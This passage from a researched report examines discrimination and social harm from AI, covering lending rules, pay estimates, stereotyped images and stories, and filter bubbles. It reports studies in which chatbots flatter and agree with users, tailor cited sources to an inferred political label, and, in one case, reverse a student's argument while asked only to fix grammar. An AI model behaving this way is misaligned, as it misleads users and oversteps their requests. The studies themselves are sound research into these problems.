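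Surveys of lenders do not separate generative models from other kinds of AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite one in which 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63 per cent relied on outside products for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

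Indirect harm is therefore more likely. A model might misread a self-employed applicant's accounts, describe the income as "irregular" in a summary, or draft the reasons for a refusal. None of the experiments above included a loan officer who could correct or adopt such mistakes.

### The rules on lending

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, religion, age and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific, so a letter that lists only "other" as the reason would be hard to defend.

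For decades Regulation B also recognised disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, ended that with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule deletes every reference to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB argues that the words "on the basis of" in the Act do not cover the effects of an action. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) disputes the change. Courts may also read the Act differently from the CFPB.

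The rule affects the two causes of unequal credit differently. If a language model raises an applicant's interest rate because their name sounds Black, that is disparate treatment, which remains illegal. A scoring model that rejects members of a group because few repayment records exist for them, or that lowers applicants' scores because of their postcode, usually causes disparate impact, which the CFPB will no longer pursue under this Act. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

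States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that the company's scoring model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test for this. The college allegedly acted as a proxy for race or ethnicity, as a postcode can. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The case concerned a scoring system, not a generative model.

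In the EU, the AI Act's duties for credit assessment, a high-risk use, do not start until December 2027.

### Prices

Evidence on unequal prices outside credit is limited. Within credit, Cook and Kazinnik cite research in which minority borrowers paid 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more in mortgage interest than comparable white borrowers, about $765 million a year in total. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds almost no difference in cost between comparable customers of the same bank and loan officer. Both findings could be right if minority borrowers more often use expensive lenders. For car loans, Bowen and colleagues cite an estimate that belonging to a minority raised the interest rate as much as having a credit score 37 points lower would.

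Shops can also use personal data to set a different price for each customer, a practice known as surveillance pricing. EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025) lists this as an economic harm but gives no measured difference between groups. An auditor could look for a difference by comparing the prices offered to pairs of accounts that differ only in one detail, such as postcode. Generative models can also affect prices through the advice they give. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which models gave less favourable advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a minority.

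### Pay

The five models in the résumé study by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with training in fairness. Over 2,484 résumés, the average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling the models to go by the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations.

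Some of this gap came from the descriptive words the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. To separate the two influences, they combined each set of words with both male and female names on 300 of the résumés. The more masculine wording raised the estimate in all four models, in both roles. In the ordinary recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in three of the four models. In the senior expert role, they raised it only in Llama, by 2.0 per cent. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

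The effect of the names is better evidence of discrimination than the effect of the wording, because an employer could argue that leading a technical team deserves more pay. The wording would still matter if men and women describe similar work differently, but the researchers took their phrases from lists written by an AI model and did not check them with people. Most of the five models are also old. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini, for which the experiment found no significant effect of the name, dates from 2024.

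A chatbot can also affect pay by advising job applicants. Sorokovikova and colleagues, in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), asked models what salary to request at the start of a negotiation. They varied the description of the user and the job, which was a junior or senior specialist position in business, engineering, law, medicine or social science, always in Denver in 2024. According to Keita and colleagues, biases were more pronounced in this advice than in the study's other two tasks, and were negligible in answers to benchmark questions. A woman who follows a lower suggestion may ask for less than the employer would have paid, and she will not see what the chatbot would have told a man.

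## Social harm: stereotypes in generated text and images

Stereotypes in generated stories and pictures can harm people directly, without an employer or a bank having to act on them first, but that also makes the harm harder to prove. A girl who asks for pictures of doctors and sees only men may come to think of medicine as men's work, feel slighted, or not notice at all. No one can calculate her loss, as they could in principle for a woman who gets worse salary advice than a man.

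### What the model adds to a prompt

When a prompt leaves out details that the output needs, a generative model supplies ones that its training made probable. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's sex, age, skin colour, clothes or surroundings, but a picture has to show all of them. A story about a student needs a name, which usually indicates the student's sex and often suggests an ethnic background.

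Suppose that a language model gives "he" a probability of 70 per cent and "she" 30 per cent. As in the carpenter example, drawing words according to these probabilities keeps the split at 70 to 30, while always taking the more likely word turns it into 100 to 0. Most chatbots run somewhere in between, at a setting called temperature. With two options, the more likely one appears with probability

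pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where k = 1 / temperature.

At a temperature of 1, the share of men stays at 70 per cent. It rises to 84 per cent at 0.5 and to 97 per cent at 0.25, although the model's estimate is still 70 per cent.

Image generators have a comparable setting, called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. If a network has learned to associate "a doctor" with looking male, strong guidance will tend to produce more men. According to Smith and colleagues, the network that generates the picture also often exaggerates skews in its data during training, because this helps it meet its training objective, and it then defaults to the most probable depiction. They also suspect that the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, may already link "doctor" with men, and that the compressed form of the picture the generator works on may lose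 details that were rare in training, such as some skin tones.

### Image audits from 2026

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) used five image generators to produce pictures of people in 151 occupations from English and German prompts. They generated four pictures per prompt, 21,140 in all, and labelled the faces with software. In both languages, more than 55 per cent of the people generated by Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were men. DALL-E 3 produced about as many women as men, and FLUX.1-dev produced more women than men.

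Within these totals, the share of women varied widely by occupation. With English prompts, women made up 14 per cent of the people in construction and maintenance, 26 per cent in technical jobs and 72 per cent in healthcare and social services. With German prompts, the figures were closer to half, at 30, 34 and 59 per cent. Part of that improvement may come from how the prompts were worded. German job titles have a feminine form and a masculine form that people also use for both sexes, and some of the German prompts used the feminine form. If the category figures include those prompts, they count pictures for which the researchers had asked for a woman. With the masculine form alone, more than 80 per cent of the people drawn by Playground and Stable Diffusion were men.

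The gender skew was no larger than the one in German employment statistics. In technical jobs, every generator except Playground was less male than the real workforce, although the 151 occupations match the official sectors only roughly. The results for ethnicity were worse:

| Generator | White faces, English prompts | White faces, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
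| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

To compare generations of models, Klassert and colleagues averaged how far each sex's share was from 50 per cent. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195, while an earlier study scored DALL-E 2 at 0.198. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.381, equivalent to an average split of 88 to 12, compared with 0.362 for an older version. Neither model family had improved by this measure. Small samples inflate this score, however. If each occupation's score came from four single portraits, a generator that drew women and men with equal probability would average about 0.19, so DALL-E 3 may be far more balanced than its score suggests.

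Luo and colleagues tested eight open-weight image generators from 2022 to 2024 and found that their bias leaned towards learned stereotype rather than scarcity. The models scored between 82 and 89 out of 100 on the benchmark's main scale, which compares the pictures with population and labour statistics. A heavily biased model can still score this high, because the scale adds one to the cosine similarity between the demographic shares in the pictures and in the statistics, then halves the result. A generator that drew only women, where half should be women, would get 85.

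Most of the newer models were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. When the prompt was "an attractive person", images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, showed 90 per cent women and 79 per cent white people. Images from its successor, SDXL, showed 69 per cent women and 95 per cent white people. Almost everyone in both models' images looked 30 or younger.

Some models also failed to show what the prompt did specify. They could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife, but not an East Asian husband with a white wife. Specifying one characteristic could change another. A fast version of SDXL drew women in 51 per cent of its pictures of "a tennis player", but in only 22 per cent when the prompt included "South Asian".

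The most recent audit covers race only. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three generators 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, and made 100 pictures for each. They never mentioned race in a prompt. An AI model labelled the people in the pictures, and the researchers compared the shares with US census data for the same occupation, place or surname. They measured the gap by total variation distance:

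TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is a racial group's share of the pictures and Q(x) its share in the census. A value of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. Flux Schnell averaged 0.310, Google's Imagen 4 Fast 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo 0.452.

All three generators showed too few Black people. Imagen showed the fewest, with 172 in about 15,000 pictures, and it drew mostly white people even for "a person from Baltimore", a city where most residents are Black. Stable Diffusion matched the census worst because it drew many more Asian people, including as chief executives. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones, but a buyer who looked only at how closely each generator matched the census would reject it. The figures for Hispanic people are unreliable because the human labellers often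 disagreed about who looked Hispanic.

An image generator could show each group equally often in every profession and still portray the groups differently. In the same audit, pictures of Black people resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did, so a user who asks for ten Black people may get ten similar faces. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias in Generative AI* that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 made women look younger and more cheerful, and men look older, with more neutral or angry expressions.

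The audits suggest that some newer generators draw men and women more evenly, but that progress on race is patchy. The audits don't cover the generators released in 2026. Mucher's group chose fast versions to save money. Luo's group found that three sped-up versions of SDXL matched the real population less well than SDXL itself, so the slower versions of Imagen and Flux may do better.

### Who struggles in a generated story

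Stories can stereotype a group through the roles its characters get as well as how often they appear. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models: ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts described everyday scenes at school, at work and between friends, siblings or couples, without mentioning race or sex. Half the prompts involved characters of equal standing, and the other half put one character in a stronger position than the other, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

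The researchers inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their race. In the stories about equals, between 71 and 84 per cent of characters were white, depending on the model and the type of scene. More than 97 per cent of the couples were a man and a woman.

When the prompt called for a weaker character, other names appeared. These are the counts for the school stories from all five models:

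| Name | Stories about equals | As star student | As struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

The last column compares the same name in two roles, so it does not depend on how common the name is overall. In one exception, PaLM 2 made a student called Amari, a mostly Black name, the star in more than a thousand stories. In another, white girls were star students more often than white boys, although at work white men had the stronger role more often than white women.

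The models invented reasons for the characters' struggles and made some of the characters foreigners, although nothing in the prompts called for this. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and has trouble in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language, until John tutors her. ChatGPT 4 wrote about Ahmed from Cairo, who is "cantankerous" and needs help with both engineering and English.

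The wording of the prompts may have influenced the results, though. Those that Shieh and colleagues quote call the star student "American" but not the struggling one, which could lead a model to portray the two as coming from different countries. Repeating the test without the word would show how much it mattered. The most extreme ratios also need careful interpretation. The ratio for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories reached 1,308.6 because they almost never got the stronger role, and a handful of additional stories could change it greatly.

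All five models are now obsolete. In 2026, Gadhia's group collected life stories from OLMo 3 and found that post-training produced more female characters but left carpenters mostly male and secretaries mostly female. Each story had one main character, so the stories don't show whether current models still give Maria the struggling role.

### Western defaults and hostile stereotypes

Western defaults and hostile stereotypes both appear when people use generators outside the United States or ask them about other countries. A model with a Western default draws a Western person or setting whenever the prompt doesn't specify one, while a hostile stereotype attaches something degrading to a particular group.

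In *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (2024), Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, describes asking Stable Diffusion for "judge" and getting a stern man in a black robe and white wig among classical columns. When she asked for an East Asian female judge, the judge smiled and wore a white robe, make-up and jewellery, and sliding doors and a plant replaced the columns. Adding "American" and "in Western courtroom" closed only part of the gap. These are single pictures, but they show why naming the desired group is not enough to avoid stereotypes, since the setting and mood changed along with the person.

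*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) summarises several reported cases of biased output. In 2023 the *Washington Post* asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a productive person" and got only men, most of them white and in suits. When it asked for a person receiving social services, it got only people who were not white, although 63 per cent of Americans on food stamps were white. A shortage of pictures of white people can't explain the second result. A Korean company withdrew a chatbot in 2021 after it called lesbians "creepy". A German civil rights group found that Luminous, a German language model, continued "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity".

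An auditor can find a default by leaving the culture out of the prompt and counting what appears, and a stereotype by naming the culture and checking what else changes. The German prompts in the *BAFIS* audit combine the two problems. Someone who writes in German may well expect a scene in Germany, which would explain some of the rise in white faces. But the labels were White, Black, Asian and Indian, with no category for people of Turkish descent, one of Germany's largest minorities. The audit therefore could not show whether they were missing or how the generators portrayed them.

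Imported categories hide caste in India even more clearly. Caste is a hereditary social rank, and Dalits, whom others once treated as "untouchable", still face discrimination. Klassert's group would label both a Dalit and a Brahmin (a member of the traditional priestly caste) "Indian", Luo's group "South Asian" and Mucher's group "Asian". All three audits would miss the stereotype if a generator drew every Dalit as a street sweeper and every Brahmin as a priest. Faces don't reliably reveal caste, so an auditor would have to name it in the prompt, or use surnames that suggest it, and compare the work, clothes and homes in the pictures. The mixed results on caste in hiring tests don't show whether a model stereotypes Dalits in text or images, because it can shortlist Dalit applicants fairly and still write demeaning stories about them.

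SHADES is a collection, in 16 languages, of stereotypes that speakers of those languages know from their own regions. This makes it better suited to finding local prejudice than an American test translated into Hindi, which contains only the stereotypes that its American authors thought of. An auditor still has to check whether a model that recognises a stereotype also uses it in its own stories.

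### Effects on readers and viewers

None of the counts above shows that anyone's beliefs changed. Zhou and colleagues warn that pictures of smiling women and stern men may affect people unconsciously, but they did not study viewers. Shieh's group did not test readers either. They relied on experiments on stereotype threat, in which reminders of a stereotype lowered people's test results, but psychologists disagree about how large and reliable this effect is.

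Some studies have tested effects on viewers. Mucher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and others in which seeing biased AI output increased people's implicit bias. Smith and colleagues cite user studies from 2015 and 2024 in which pictures changed what people believed about the make-up of real groups. The 2015 study predates modern image generators, so it shows at most that skewed pictures in general can mislead. The direction of these findings is plausible, but a school or publisher cannot estimate from direction alone how much harm to expect.

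A useful experiment would measure how much generated images change people's beliefs. For example, researchers could show one group 20 generated engineers, 2 of them women, and another group 20 engineers, 10 of them women, then ask both groups what share of real engineers are women. If the answers averaged 20 and 26 per cent, the effect would be 6 percentage points. The researchers would also have to repeat the question a month later and check whether the two groups made different choices, such as whom to interview, because a changed estimate that fades by the next day is a much smaller harm than a changed career plan.

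Accurate pictures could have the same effect. Mucher's group imagines a girl who asks her school's AI system for a lawyer six times, gets a white man each time and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. About 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black. A generator that matched this figure would still produce no Black lawyers in six pictures about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). To prevent this, the school would have to choose, for educational reasons rather than to correct an error, to show a higher proportion of Black lawyers than the profession has.

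The evidence for harm to dignity is more direct, because this harm can occur without changing anyone's beliefs. In interviews and focus groups covered by Smith's survey, people recognised stereotypes in generated pictures and described them as disparaging. These studies show that people feel insulted, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Stereotyped pictures can also affect later models. Xiang cites a Bloomberg analysis from 2023 in which women were 3 per cent of the generated judges, compared with 34 per cent of real US judges. If developers train new models mainly on such pictures, those models could generate even fewer female judges. The effect depends on how much generated material developers let into their training data.

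### What discrimination law covers

Discrimination law mostly protects people against being denied something, such as a job or a loan, and a stereotyped picture does not do that by itself. EU law forbids direct and indirect discrimination on grounds of sex, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation, but only in certain areas of life, such as employment. Intent doesn't matter, so a company cannot excuse its software by saying the bias was accidental. But according to Hacker and colleagues, many of these rules concern the distribution of resources. To use those rules against a generated text, someone would have to show how it led to unequal opportunities.

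Words alone can amount to discrimination in some settings. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that a company discriminated directly when it said publicly that it would not hire people of certain ethnic origins. An employer could face the same claim if a chatbot put such a sentence into its job advertisement. Stories in which a chatbot makes every engineer a man differ from such an advertisement because they are not about a vacancy.

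Hacker et al. sort the possible cases into content that disadvantages a protected group, harassment, and "hard cases" such as harmful stereotypes and the absence of some groups from the output. Abusive content is the easiest to recognise, because a single output can be enough. In 2023 a campaign group asked Google's chatbot Bard to promote 100 false and potentially harmful claims. Bard produced text promoting 96 of them, including a statement that the Holocaust never happened, which is a crime to say in some European countries. The absence of a group is much harder to challenge. A single picture of a male doctor is not discriminatory, and a user who sees three of them cannot know what the system shows everyone else. A claimant would need hundreds of outputs and an agreed benchmark to compare them with.

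The chapter therefore proposes making the developer and the company that uses the model jointly liable, and requiring tests and audits for bias. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap because its duties on training data apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, not to ordinary story writing.

US law leaves out even more. Xiang explains that it covers specific areas, such as employment, credit and housing, and that a stereotype is generally not actionable unless it leads to a loss in one of them. If a manager uses a chatbot to write performance reviews, and it calls women "good team players" and men "strong leaders", the women may have a claim once the reviews affect promotions. Their claim would be against the employer rather than the developer that built the model.

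Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Xiang thinks it is unclear whether the law also covers text or images generated by a service's own model. Her courtroom images illustrate the difficulty because they contained stereotypes despite her instructions.

### The argument from free expression

A novelist may lawfully write a book in which every doctor is a man, and some legal scholars argue that a generative model's output deserves similar protection, because it is the developer's speech and because users have a right to receive it. US courts have treated even bans on hate speech as unconstitutional since *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* in 1992, and Xiang concludes that a ban on milder stereotypes would almost certainly fail.

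Mucher and colleagues argue that if a public body made AI companies meet demographic targets in generated images, it could be forcing them to express a message they had not chosen. Such a rule would be upheld only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Fixed quotas also produce absurd results for historical subjects, as Google found in 2024.

European law gives governments more power to restrict speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets governments limit it to protect the rights of others, and it does not protect hate speech. But a story in which the nurse is a woman is far from hate speech, and a court would still have to decide whether restricting it was proportionate.

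The objection is weaker against rules that only require information. Xiang suggested in 2024 that developers should have to assess their models for stereotypes. Later US cases make the wording of such a duty important. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a court objected to a law that made companies judge whether their content might harm children. In a 2025 Texas case, another court declined to block a requirement that platforms disclose how their algorithms select content. Mucher's group infers that a public body could probably ask for measurements of a model's output before buying the model, as long as the company does not have to give an opinion on whether the output is harmful. A school district could then compare the figures for several generators and decide for itself which pictures its pupils should see.

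## Social harm: filter bubbles

A filter bubble forms when software uses its records about someone to choose what they see, so that they mostly see information that fits their existing views and interests. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and popularized it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In one of his tests, two friends searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. The uprising was prominent on one friend's first page of results and missing from the other's. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried several political searches with five people of different views and found only minor differences in their results. Both tests were far too small to establish how much personalization changes search results in general.

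### How the loop works

A news app records which articles a reader opens, trains a model on those records, shows more of what the model expects the reader to open, and trains again on the new clicks. Suppose an app starts with 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning articles a week. The reader opens 12 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 8 per cent of the others, which makes six clicks and four. If the app divides the next 100 articles in proportion to the clicks, 60 will lean left. The same habits then produce 7.2 clicks and 3.2 on average, so the left-leaning share rises to 69 per cent. Each week

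(left shown / right shown) next week = (left shown / right shown) this week × 12/8.

After five rounds the ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and 88 per cent of the articles lean left, although the reader's taste has not changed. The clicks depend partly on which articles the app chose to show earlier, but the app treats them as a measure of the reader's taste alone. If it divided the clicks by the number of articles shown, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

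The problem here comes mostly from behavioural records, not from an unrepresentative corpus. The app began with a balanced set of articles, so an auditor who counted them would find no imbalance, and adding more articles would not help.

### What chatbots add

Many chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how one stored sentence changes the sources that six current models cite, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with 3,000 trials in all. For each question, their search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. The average effects were:

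| Stored sentence about the user | Change in the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher is among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | A right-leaning source replaces a left-leaning one in about one answer in five |
| Is a Democrat | Small shift to the left, not significant |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Shift to the right, about as large as for a Republican; 6 more answers per 100 cite the false article |
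| Keeps a houseplant | None detected |

The models inferred a preference from the Republican label without any request from the user, whereas a user who likes a publisher may be glad to see more of it. The rise in citations of false articles came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54 per cent of answers, up from 24. The three OpenAI models never cited them. A model can cite an article to contradict it, so these figures don't measure endorsement. Hagar used an open test system, and commercial products may handle stored facts differently. But *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to the political views it had inferred for the account owner.

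A model can also adapt to an opinion that the user states in the conversation. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates this from adaptation to a political label. In the study, 13 models commented on 450 invented news items, with or without a description of the user's political type and with or without a stated opinion. The models that adapted most to opinions were not necessarily those that adapted most to labels. Adapting to a label alone is a form of stereotyping, because the model guesses what a person thinks from the group they belong to.

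### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

A search engine lists sources for the user to choose from, whereas a chatbot combines them into one answer. Chatbots could therefore broaden what people read, since users can no longer skip the sources they dislike. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early test of this with GPT-4. The study randomly assigned 115 Americans to a conventional search engine, a chatbot with links to its sources, or a chatbot without links. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents about healthcare, student debt or cities that shelter undocumented immigrants.

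The researchers classified each query by whether it favoured the person's existing view, then subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of favourable ones. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. Since people asked three or four questions each, 15 points amounts to about half a question per person. Links to sources made no difference. Participants' attitudes did not change. The chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of the search engine users, but the chatbot users later showed a stronger preference for an article that agreed with them over one that didn't.

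In a second experiment, some people used a chatbot that took their side. The difference rose to 43 points, compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot, and attitudes hardened slightly, by 0.27 on a six-point scale. People did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. A chatbot that took the opposite side barely changed the questions people asked.

### Experiments on social media feeds

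People who doubt the filter bubble theory point out that most feeds are more varied than it suggests. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined data on all active adult US Facebook users in 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of the content in their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from those with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. News made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

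The same team reduced the like-minded content shown to some of 23,377 volunteers for three months around the 2020 election. Such content made up 36 per cent of what they saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. But content from politically neutral sources replaced most of what was removed, so these volunteers saw only a little more content from the other side.

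In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube. In three of their four experiments, which had 8,883 participants altogether, the site offered four videos after each one watched. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the last video, and for others the split was even. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

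An experiment on X suggests that a feed algorithm can influence users' views even if switching it off does not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect, partly because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. The volunteers on Facebook were also existing users, so their unchanged attitudes do not show that the feed never influenced them.

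The result on X is weak evidence for filter bubbles. The algorithm promoted conservative content in general, instead of showing users more content from their own side, and it did not significantly affect partisanship or hostility between the parties.

Experiments on individual users also miss any effect that ranking has on what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may lead people to write more divisive posts, because these win attention. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts that were written to rank well in the algorithmic one.

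### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint, reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased.

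*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a commentary from United Nations University, compares an agreeable chatbot to a mirror that slightly amplifies a person's beliefs. It relies partly on a mathematical proof by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues that such a chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. The proof shows that this can happen under its assumptions, but doesn't establish how often it happens.

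The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected them to move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not drive them apart.

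This is less surprising than it sounds, because although supporting arguments outnumbered opposing ones by 63 per cent, about 38 per cent of the arguments still went against the user. That may be more than people think of on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that regular users expect flattery and discount it.

The two sets of results are compatible. The preprint compared deliberately agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study. Most of the 30 decisions in their own study were not about party politics, and people may be less likely to discount flattery when a chatbot defends their political side. None of these experiments followed people through months of conversations with a chatbot that remembers them.

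### The opposite problem: the same answer for everyone

A chatbot can also narrow what people read by giving everyone the same answer. If most of the training data takes one view of a question, the model may present that view to all users, whatever their own views. Cultural defaults in generated pictures are a visible example of this uniformity. It differs from a filter bubble, in which the answers follow each user's views. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking the same question from accounts with different histories and checking whether the answers change to match each account's views or hardly vary.

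The corpus only partly explains the loss of variety. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that earlier research most often attributes this loss to post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace it to pretraining. They fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, but the model most often compared time to a river. When the researchers added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and wrote about rivers in 48 of 100 attempts. Changing this took five to seven copies of the sandwich example. The preference for rivers therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought it out. But in a preliminary check, frequency in the corpus alone could not predict which answers a model would settle on.

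Uniform answers from chatbots can also make what people write more uniform. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. The chatbot may not have caused this, because participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have let it write more.

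A second test avoids that problem by comparing three models' revisions of 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars with the students' own revisions. The students made smaller changes in varied directions, while the models moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. In one case, Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed a student's claim that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages.

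Personalization can make writing less uniform, but it can also make filter bubbles worse. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when personalization preserves differences between writers. The same stored details that help a chatbot keep someone's style could also lead it to repeat their opinions.

### When the difference follows race or sex

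Most filter bubbles follow a person's clicks or opinions, so they are not discrimination in the legal sense, but they can be when what people see depends on a protected characteristic. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites one study in which chatbots' answers changed systematically with the user's race, gender and age, and another in which models' performance varied with the user's attributes even in mathematics and programming. A user who gets a worse answer to a maths problem because of their gender suffers a more definite loss than one who sees less varied news.

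The feedback loop that narrows a news feed can also exclude people from jobs and homes by limiting who sees the adverts. Suppose a platform shows a warehouse job to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 30 men and 20 women click. To maximise clicks from the next 10,000 showings, the platform will give them all to men, with an expected 300 clicks instead of 250 from an even split. Women then receive 1,000 of the 12,000 showings, or about 8 per cent, although they made 40 per cent of the first clicks. This can happen without the employer asking for a male audience, and women who are not shown the advert may not learn of the vacancy.

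Ezzell calls it unfair to show low-income people college adverts only from for-profit colleges, but this is an example, not a measured case. Housing adverts are more likely to raise legal problems. In April 2024 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development issued guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to housing and credit adverts on digital platforms.

An advertiser can check for skewed delivery by targeting equal numbers of men and women and asking the platform how many of each saw the advert. Counting clicks or applications is not enough, because a shortage of female applicants could mean either that women were not interested in the job or that the platform showed the advert to few of them.

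## Loss of freedom: recidivism scores, policing and courts

Predictions based on arrest records can be misleading, just like those based on clicks on a job advert, but here the person affected may go to jail. Researchers have studied how the predictive models used by courts affect real defendants, whereas evidence about language models in criminal justice comes almost entirely from laboratory tests.

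### What a recidivism score predicts

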